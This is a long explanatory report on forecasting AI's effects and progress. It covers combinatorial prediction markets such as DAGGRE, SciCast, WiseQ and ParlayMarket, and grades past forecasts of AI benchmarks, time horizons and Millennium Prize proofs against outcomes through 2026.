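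Scenarios account for a small share of the variance because the economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise, and they give rapid progress a 14% chance. The variance from that split is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12, about 5% of the total of 2.23. Someone who believed that rapid progress would bring growth of 10% or more would get a very different breakdown, but few people in the sample believed this.

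The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, although the economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was. A quarter of them gave it 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so separating them would add roughly three percentage points to the scenarios' share. A larger problem is that two people can interpret "rapid" differently. One might imagine superb software and clumsy robots, and the other might imagine both improving together. Some of the disagreement that looks economic may therefore be about AI, though the respondents' written explanations were fairly consistent.

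Economists expect 59.2% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 under slow AI progress, and 55.0% under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues convert the difference into about 10 million lost jobs, but note that this doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress probably differs in other ways too.

Respondents also answered the causal question directly, estimating what each of six policies would change compared with a world that adopted none of them. The median economist expected a retraining programme to add 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth and 0.5 percentage points to the share of people working or seeking work by 2030. No tournament can score that answer, because nobody will see the same economy both with and without the programme.

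## Can people use markets that let them bet on combinations of events?

When organisers ask conditional questions one at a time, the answers can contradict each other. A combinatorial market avoids this by using one joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible combination of outcomes. People can bet on any part of it, including on one event given another, and the market then recalculates every affected price.

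In 2003 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, planned to open a market for bets on combinations of political and economic events in the Middle East. In *The Policy Analysis Market*, Polk, Hanson and colleagues describe the kind of trader they had in mind, such as an expert on Jordan who may know how a long war in Iraq would affect the Jordanian monarchy without knowing how long the war will last. An ordinary market, with one price per event, gives the expert no way to bet on that knowledge. The Pentagon cancelled the project before trading began.

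### One bet, step by step

Suppose people can bet on three questions about AI on a site. A is whether a new chip factory will open on schedule, B is whether a company will train a model with ten times as much computing power as any today, and C is whether an AI system will pass a certain exam. Traders' bets give A a 20% chance and B and C a 50% chance each. They also give C an 80% chance if B happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. So far, no bets have linked A to B or C.

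A trader who thinks the factory would help raises the market's probability of B given A from 50% to 70%. The market uses Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule with *b* set at 100, so the trader gains 100 ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 34 points if A and B both happen, and loses 51 if A happens but B doesn't. If A doesn't happen, the trader neither gains nor loses.

The overall chance of B rises from 50% to 54%, because 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54, and C rises to 52%. The chance of A stays at 20%. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, point out that Hanson's logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule under which a bet on B given A leaves the chance of A unchanged. The expert on Jordan can therefore bet on the monarchy given a long war without accidentally changing the price of a long war.

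If the factory then opens on schedule, the chance of B rises to 70% and C to 62%, although nobody has placed another bet on either. Conversely, if B happens before anyone knows about the factory, the chance of A rises from 20% to 26%.

These automatic updates help a site with few active forecasters by keeping neglected questions current, but they can also spread mistakes. If the factory has no bearing on B, its opening still moves B to 70% when 50% is right, which adds 0.04 to B's expected Brier score until somebody corrects the price.

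As with conditional questions in a poll, the trader has little incentive to bet on B given A. Correcting an ordinary question from 50% to 70% earns an expected 8.2 points, but the same correction to B given A earns only 1.6, because A has only a 20% chance.

### Storing a billion outcomes

A joint distribution quickly becomes too large to store as questions are added. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, 20 have more than a million, and 30 have more than a billion. A program that kept a separate probability for each combination would run out of memory long before it reached the hundreds of questions in SciCast.

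DAGGRE and SciCast instead stored the distribution as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one question to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The dependence is statistical and need not be causal. For each question, the network stores one set of probabilities for every combination of answers to the questions with arrows pointing to it. If 30 yes/no questions form a chain, each depending directly on only the one before, the first needs one probability and the other 29 need two each. The network can therefore describe all billion combinations with 59 numbers.

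Laskey and colleagues give a real example from SciCast, a set of 18 questions on environmental topics such as the extent of Arctic sea ice, the US sardine catch and the number of California sea lions. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers. Listing the probability of every combination of answers would have taken more than 200 billion numbers, but the network needed about 1,500.

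The program also has to update the network quickly after each bet, so it sorts the questions into small overlapping groups and stores the probability of each combination of answers within a group. The 18 environmental questions form 11 groups of two to four questions. After a bet, the program updates the group that contains it, then updates the neighbouring groups through the questions they share, and continues until it has covered the network. In the factory example, A and B form one group and B and C form another, so a change to A reaches C through B.

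The amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the largest group. Adding a yes/no question to a group doubles the number of combinations in it, while adding another small group to the network requires very little extra computation.

This method allows linked bets only between questions in the same group. SciCast's questions on water quality and on humanity's ecological footprint were in different groups, so a bet on one given the other required a new link. DAGGRE did not allow such bets. The final version of SciCast did, with a minimum bet that rose with the amount of computing the new link required.

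SciCast's traders had no reason to remove a link between two questions once it stopped being useful. To remove a link, they would have to set the probabilities to exactly the values at which the questions are independent, and traders gain nothing from that precision. SciCast never had to delete a link, but a market that ran for many years might.

### Using the same points twice

Linked bets can use up a trader's points unnecessarily. Suppose the trader in the factory example has 100 points and also thinks a delayed factory would make B less likely, so they lower the chance of B given no A from 50% to 30%.

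| Outcome | Bet on B given A | Bet on B given no A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +34 | 0 | +34 |
| A without B | −51 | 0 | −51 |
| B without A | 0 | −51 | −51 |
| Neither | 0 | +34 | +34 |

A simple market would set aside 51 points for each bet, or 102 in all, and would reject the second bet because the trader has only 100. But the factory either opens on schedule or it doesn't, so only one bet can count, and the trader can lose at most 51 points.

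DAGGRE and SciCast avoided the problem by calculating the trader's worst result across all combinations of outcomes and rejecting only bets that could leave the trader below zero. After the first bet, the trader still has 100 points in every outcome without A, so they can lower the probability of B given no A to as low as 18%. A market that didn't reuse points this way would count only the 49 points left after the first bet and stop the trader at 31%.

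The savings grow with the number of alternatives. Hanson and colleagues describe a trader who bets on an event under each of nine conditions, only one of which can happen. At 50 cents each, the nine bets cost $4.50, but the trader is certain to get at least $4 back. If traders couldn't reuse that guaranteed money, someone with detailed knowledge of how events are related would soon run out of money to bet on it.

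### Laboratory tests

Polk and colleagues tested markets in combinations of events at the California Institute of Technology while designing the Middle East market. They gave groups of students private information, modelled on what they expected real traders to know, and compared three kinds of market. Hanson's market maker and a call market, which collects orders and settles them together, let the students trade on combinations of events. The third market offered only single events and did worse than the other two. The designers chose the market maker because of its results in these tests, and they also liked that it can work with any number of traders. They expected little trading on most combinations, even with the planned 10,000 people.

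Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida added polls to the comparison in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009). They asked isolated individuals for probabilities, rewarded them using a scoring rule, and combined their answers in two ways. The easier version had three people and three yes/no questions, and the harder one had six people and eight questions, which have 256 combinations of answers. Hanson concludes in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments have confirmed that combinatorial markets are feasible and accurate.

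These results show that small groups can use combinatorial markets when the relationships between events matter and everyone is paying attention. In the laboratory, however, the experimenters chose the questions and made sure that some participants held information about how the questions were linked, so volunteers on a public website might not find the relationships themselves.

Small groups may also do well without a market. *Prediction Markets*, another laboratory study, found that when information was complex and there were few traders, a repeated poll beat a market with an order book. In this kind of poll, also known as the Delphi method, people answer the same questions over several rounds so that they can revise their answers.

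### WiseQ and the 2012 US elections

The best public test of whether people will bet on combinations of events was WiseQ, a play-money game that Microsoft Research ran from 16 September to 6 November 2012. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes the game. Players could bet on the presidential, Senate, House and governors' races, as well as on the monthly jobs figures, the number of electoral votes, or whether one party would win an unbroken path of states from Canada to Mexico.

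WiseQ was easier to use than a market where people have to enter conditional probabilities. Players picked one of 23 kinds of prediction from a menu, chose the states and parties, and saw the result as an ordinary sentence with its current odds and payout. They decided how many of their 1,400 points to spend on it.

WiseQ ran many small markets side by side instead of using a Bayesian network. A program looked for contradictions between their prices and traded to remove them. For example, the chance that the Democrats win Ohio must equal the chance that they win both Ohio and Virginia plus the chance that they win Ohio but lose Virginia. If a player's bet broke this rule, the program adjusted the other prices to restore it.

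Of the 680 people who signed up, 437 traded, making 3,137 trades. They bought 514 different predictions, 261 of which had only one buyer. With an order book, most of these 261 would probably have had no seller, which supports Dudík and colleagues' view that a market maker is essential.

More than a third of the traders bet on a combination at least once, but combinations made up only about 17% of purchases, going by Dudík and colleagues' figures for each kind of prediction. The twelve most popular combinations attracted about 14,000 points, compared with about 166,000 for the twelve most popular simple predictions. The median trader bought only four predictions of any kind in seven weeks.

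The market did produce answers that ordinary forecasts could not. On 4 October, the morning after the first presidential debate, it gave Mitt Romney a 17% chance of winning the presidency and a 41% chance if he won Ohio. It gave Barack Obama more than a 90% chance if he won Ohio.

Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ with PredictWise, a forecast that combined opinion polls, larger betting markets and a statistical model. WiseQ had a better logarithmic score on the presidential contests for most of the campaign, but a slightly worse one on the 33 Senate races. It was well calibrated on close races and too cautious on safe ones, while PredictWise was too cautious on both.

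WiseQ's lead was larger for forecasts about pairs of states, such as whether Ohio and Virginia would go to the same party. PredictWise did not forecast pairs, so Dudík and colleagues derived pair forecasts from its state forecasts in two ways. One method treated the states as independent, and the other assumed that a candidate would win states in a fixed order, from safest to least safe. WiseQ beat both versions.

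The traders deserve only part of the credit for this. WiseQ's opening prices for the presidential contests were already very accurate, and the designers set the opening prices for pairs with a formula that could allow for states' tendency to vote alike. The evidence is also weaker than the 1,275 pairs of contests suggest, because they all belonged to one national election and a single late swing would have changed many of them together.

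To measure the benefit of linking, Dudík and colleagues replayed the trades through two simulated markets, one that kept related prices consistent and one that treated every market separately. They judged each at its best setting of *b*. Under the logarithmic score, the linked market did better on all three groups of predictions. Under the quadratic score, which works like the Brier score, it had a clear advantage only on the Senate, House and governors' races, and the separate markets did slightly better on the presidential contests. A replay can't show how traders would have reacted to different prices, and the researchers had to guess how much each person would have been willing to pay. Linking seems to help most where few people are trading, but the evidence for this is modest.

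No single value of *b* suited every question in the replay. The best value was about 3,000 for the presidential contests and about 20 for the others, which had far less trading. A market on obscure AI questions would therefore need a small *b* so that a few trades could correct the price, but a small *b* would also shrink the already small profit from each correction.

### What DAGGRE and SciCast asked of their users

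DAGGRE and SciCast required more of users than WiseQ did. Hanson and colleagues list the steps in a linked forecast. The user first chose a question and one or more assumptions about other questions. The site then showed the current probability under those assumptions, whether the user already stood to gain or lose if the event happened, and the highest and lowest probabilities the user could afford to set. The user then entered a new probability or gave up.

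Each step is reasonable, but to complete them all, a user must notice that two questions are related, find both, and think in conditional probabilities. With WiseQ, users only had to do the first two, and its menu helped them do so.

DAGGRE opened in 2011 as an ordinary market and added linked forecasts in October 2012, about seven months before it closed. More than 3,000 people made at least one forecast while it was open. On an average day, about 20 people made a total of about 80 forecasts.

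There is little evidence that linked forecasts made DAGGRE or SciCast more accurate. DAGGRE trailed the Good Judgment Project in ACE, but it ran without linked forecasts for most of the competition, so the result is weak evidence about whether they help. SciCast's average error of 0.3 covers linked and ordinary forecasts together. Laskey and colleagues' 2018 paper tests the software's speed and memory use, not the forecasts' accuracy, and doesn't report how many people made linked forecasts.

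Another weakness of thin markets is that one trader's experiment can become the market's forecast when few people are watching. In a presentation on SciCast, Laskey and colleagues traced an odd point on the project's calibration chart to one person, who had briefly moved a forecast to the top of its range and then back.

### Computers cope better than people

Computing power did not limit either market much. Hanson reported on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that an ordinary laptop could update a network of a thousand questions, with groups of about ten, in a fraction of a second. Laskey and colleagues' software supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000.

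Keeping track of every trader's possible gains and losses was harder than keeping track of the probabilities. DAGGRE's record for each trader covered the whole network, including questions the trader had never bet on, while SciCast stored only the questions each person had bet on. In Laskey and colleagues' simulations of sports tournaments, DAGGRE's method took about eight times as long as their best new one and used about six times as much memory. They planned to install the new method in SciCast if the market became slow, but it never did.

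Computing becomes an obstacle when many questions depend directly on many others, because the groups of linked questions become too large. Hanson admits on the blog that people's best understanding of the world does not fit into small groups, and he describes markets with more than millions of probabilities as an open research problem.

Forecasters' attention runs out much sooner. DAGGRE's 100 or so questions formed 4,950 pairs. At 80 forecasts a day, covering every pair once would have taken two months, even if each forecast had linked a different pair. SciCast's 800 questions formed 319,600 pairs, which would have taken more than four years at 200 forecasts a day. Most pairs are unrelated, but someone still has to find the related ones.

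A good choice of questions can ease both problems. Thirty questions about AI might all be related, because faster progress would affect investment, jobs, regulation and accidents. Linking every pair would take 435 links and put all 30 questions in one group. But if they move together mainly because of the pace of AI progress, an organiser can add one question about that pace, with the answers slow, moderate and rapid, and link each of the 30 questions only to that one. Each yes/no question then needs three probabilities, one for each pace, and the pace question needs two. The whole network needs 92 probabilities, and its largest groups contain only two questions. Questions that are related for other reasons, such as two about the same company, would need an extra link between them.

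An organiser could build a network like this without a market by asking a panel for the 92 numbers directly. If 15 people answered each question, that would take 1,380 answers, or about four from each of LEAP's 339 experts. The organiser would then have a consistent set of forecasts that updates automatically when one question resolves, without waiting for volunteers to discover which bets are worth making.

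### Learning the links from bets

Commercial exchanges have since made bets on combinations more common, mainly in sport. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the exchange Kalshi handles parlays, which are bets that pay only if several events all happen. A trader asks for a price, and professional dealers reply with quotes. These quotes don't have to be consistent, so a bet on two events can cost more than a bet on one of them alone, even though both events together can't be more likely than either. Combinations also cost more to trade. Among markets of similar size, the average gap between the buying and selling price was 11.9 cents for combinations and 5.1 cents for single events.

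ParlayMarket is a design for a market maker that learns how events are related from the parlays people buy. It stores one number for each event and one for each pair of events, which comes to 465 numbers for 30 events. Suppose it estimates a 25% chance that events A and B both happen, and a trader buys that combination until the price reaches 35%. The market maker then adjusts its numbers to bring its estimate closer to 35% and recalculates every other price. Nobody has to specify the links between events in advance or pay extra to add one.

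The design can only approximate relationships among three or more events. For example, it would struggle with three safety systems where any two can fail harmlessly but the failure of all three causes a disaster. Rana and colleagues prove that its prices approach the best approximation possible using pairs. They also prove that the operator's expected loss grows at most with the square of the number of events, and that no design can do better in the worst case, since there may be something to learn about every pair.

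ParlayMarket was tested in simulations with four to nine related events. Well-informed traders profited from any wrong price, so the operator's losses show how wrong the prices were. When traders bet on every possible combination, ParlayMarket lost less than every rival except one that knew the true probabilities. It lost more than all of its rivals when traders bet only on single events, because it had no evidence about how the events were related.

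The favourable simulations picked every contract equally often. With nine events, 502 of the 511 possible contracts are combinations, so about 98% of the simulated trades were parlays. Among real traders on WiseQ, about 17% of trades were parlays. The simulations don't show how well the design would work with a mixture like WiseQ's.

Rana and colleagues also replayed 5,436 parlays that people had bought on Kalshi for the professional basketball games of 7 March 2026. Acting as a dealer beside Kalshi's ordinary markets, the program would have accepted 3,973 of them and made about $114,000. The sellers of all 5,436 parlays made about $244,000 at the prices people paid. The program's profits were steadier for their size, with a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 1.00 against 0.72. This shows that the program could run a sensible business, but profit doesn't measure forecasting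 accuracy, and the test covered only six games.

Those six games attracted more parlays than WiseQ attracted trades of any kind in seven weeks. People will bet on combinations if they enjoy the subject and can win money. Questions about chip exports and AI safety laws are less fun, so an organiser would probably have to pay for such bets. The organiser could pay for them on a random half of the related pairs, then compare the accuracy of the market's conditional prices on each half to see whether the payments improved the forecasts.

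## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most of the experiments so far covered politics, economics and elections. The record of AI forecasts is shorter. It begins with surveys in which researchers guessed when machines would master particular skills, and includes tournament questions whose answers are now known.

### From 2016 to 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans or writing a history essay for a high school class. About seven years later, Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones had arrived early and six late. He judged that AI achieved the history essay in 2023, the year the researchers had expected. According to Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, progress was slower than the researchers expected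 in robotics and games and faster in language and programming.

The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. Their median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138.

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran the first forecasting contest on AI benchmarks in 2021, with skilled forecasters at the company Hypermind. Benchmarks are standard tests that researchers use to compare models. In January 2021, the best model had solved about 7% of MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored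 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new. By the time Alexander graded it, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median date and none later. Three had already happened when the survey went out. The researchers expected a computer to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, but Alexander's judges agreed that a program had done so in 2019.

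The count of nine milestones early and none late exaggerates the researchers' bias. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 no milestone could yet be late. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, also reached five of the milestones at once, so those five misses are closer to one surprise than to five. Still, eight of the nine arrived before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of 32 milestones would be expected ever to arrive that early.

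Forecasters can learn from such surprises. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new one-year forecasts for MATH and MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, slightly above it.

Metaculus users have also done worse on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple formula based on past frequency by 1.25 points on all the questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions, which may just have been harder.

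### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT's participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. They went through four stages of discussion, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

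In September 2025 the institute scored the 38 near-term questions that had resolved, four of which concerned AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
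| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions, assigning about two and a half times as much probability to the actual results. But across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate.

The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, which helps to explain the difference. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters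 in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, which would put it ahead of roughly five participants in six if accuracy follows a bell curve. But the median did not beat a simple program that extended each current trend, and the evidence that it beat a program that predicted no change was weak. These programs had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

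### LEAP's panel and its forecasts

LEAP began almost three years after the XPT. Its organisers wanted to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others.

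People who agree to take long surveys may differ from those who refuse, so the team gave extra weight to respondents who resembled under-represented groups. This did not change the main results. Panelists see past data for each question, and their pay depends partly on a proper scoring rule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster 90 minutes.

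These are some of the median expert's forecasts from 2025:

| Quantity | Recent figure | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US electricity used by AI | 1% | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | – | 18% | – |
| Share of adults using AI daily for companionship | 6% | – | 15% | 30% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from drugs found with AI | – | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |

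The median expert also expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test whose problems might take a doctoral student several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. All three groups expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who predicted that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

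The first clear miss came from the fourth survey, in November and December 2025. It asked for forecasts of the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

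The panel's forecast was too low, but probably by less than that result suggests. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four leading models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 20% would get five or more right about one time in six, and because the question counts the best score from any model, a high score by luck is more likely.

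### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's second survey included a larger miss. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. In August and September 2025, when mathematicians had solved only one, LEAP asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by each of three dates. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their answers. The last column shows the Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the median forecast would receive if the answer is yes.

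| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Brier score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 0.16 |

A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by producing infinite speeds. *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026) reports that a group of AI agents produced the proof and that the company checked it with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, found with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding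 AI, 2026). The communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Assistance counts under the question only if the contribution was "likely not producible without AI". People are arguing over who deserves credit for the September proof, and a strict judge might ask whether mathematicians were already close to it. The Riemann proof is a clearer case, since nobody had proved the 1859 hypothesis without AI. On the plain wording, AI has met the condition for all three dates.

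Some of the low forecasts seem to have been partly about the prize committee's timetable, so the median is an imperfect record of what the panel thought AI could do. Panelists with low estimates often pointed out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made a yes on the 2027 and 2030 questions almost impossible. If the question needed an award, neither proof could satisfy it before late 2028, so the 2027 question would resolve no and the median forecast of 10% would score 0.01 instead of 0.81.

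Forecasters on Metaculus were also surprised. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. In June 2026, three months before the first proof, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) had a median of December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. Its terms are also stricter, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

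The AI researchers Grace surveyed had been even more pessimistic. Their median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey.

### Time horizons

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's time horizons. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

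When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 18-minute gap between the May figure and the experts' median would take about two weeks to cover. They also measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

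The 27-hour figure is a 50% horizon, so it can't settle a question about the 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio held, 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about five hours, well above the panel's medians. The median expert had given even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. At the same pace, going from five hours to eight would take another two or three months.

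This conversion is rough because METR changed its tasks and the ratio varies between models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old tasks. To do well on such a question, forecasters must predict both how good models will be and whether the test can still measure them.

People who follow these figures closely have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the year's progress in software engineering. A month later, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called them much too conservative. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, from February, noted that time horizons were doubling every 3.5 months but predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November report shows no sign of a slowdown.

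### How far panelists have changed their minds

The eighth survey also repeated a question from the first about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The institute compared responses only from people who had answered the question both times.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
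|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between them. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down. The averages therefore rose because many people shifted modestly, rather than everyone becoming convinced. The survey took place before the autumn's proofs, and later rounds will show how much those changed panelists' views.

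### Why a whole crowd can miss in the same direction

Crowd forecasts are usually more accurate than this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts predicted, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

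Averaging works by cancelling errors that point in different directions. Write *x* for each person's forecast, *m* for the average forecast and *t* for the truth. Then

average of (*x* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*x* − *m*)²

Forecasters' average squared error equals the squared error of their combined forecast plus the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. Averaging the forecasts removes only the variance. The Hypermind forecasters' combined estimate for MATH was 37 points too low. If individual forecasts typically differed from the average by five points, the forecasters' average squared error was 37² + 5² = 1,394 and the combined forecast's was 37² = 1,369, so averaging reduced squared error by only 2%.

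Extremizing makes a shared error worse. For example, LEAP's forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 was 10%. Extremizing it by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 3.6%, which worsens the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.93 if the answer is yes.

Discussion can also spread errors. XPT participants forecast how much the most expensive training run, the computation that produces a model, would cost in 2030. The experts started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters but lowered them after the two groups talked, and both ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence and one of its readers. Cotra thought the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The question is still open, but if Cotra was right, the experts' initial estimates were better than their revised ones.

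The Good Judgment Project's most successful training lesson was to ask how often similar events have happened, and this habit may have caused some of the shared error. One Millennium Prize Problem has been solved in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. From September 2025, that rate implies a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and a 19% chance by the end of 2030, close to LEAP's medians of 10% and 20%. Many of the panelists with low estimates cited this record. It is a sensible starting point for predicting what human mathematicians will solve, but a poor guide to a new kind of solver that improves every few months.

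The forecasts of time horizons fit a similar explanation. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December is one doubling about every seven months, the pace METR originally measured for models released between 2019 and early 2025. Newer models were already improving twice as fast. Extending a trend is better than assuming that nothing will change, but forecasters also have to decide which period of the trend to extend.

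### Forecasts that were too fast

It is tempting to conclude that everyone should simply forecast faster progress. Some of the forecasts that did so were wrong as well.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. That August, readers of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared the scenario with events. Its curve for the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025, while the newly released GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In April 2026, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. The scenario also projected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%.

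In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution to research was also ahead of their scenario, by five months. They used METR's estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The five-month figure is uncertain because METR's estimate of the rate of progress ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

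AI has often changed work and business more slowly than predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. One came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad. The other four failed. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site tracks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be bold, so its results don't show that forecasts in general overestimate the speed of progress.

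Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader case using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' use of AI. An extrapolation from general benchmark scores put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work inside the company, about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation to 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was probably too high because METR's November measurements reached 27 hours only at 50%. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone to finish, which would lower the measured horizon, as Naam discusses. But 12 minutes would be 25 times shorter than even a five-hour horizon. METR says that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work and that AI agents do worse on messy ones.

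Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve on problems whose answers a computer can check, and to overestimate how quickly robots would improve and AI would replace people at work. A plausible explanation is that companies can train models on checkable problems over and over, while replacing a worker also depends on customers, managers and regulators. Too few forecasting questions about work have resolved to test this properly.

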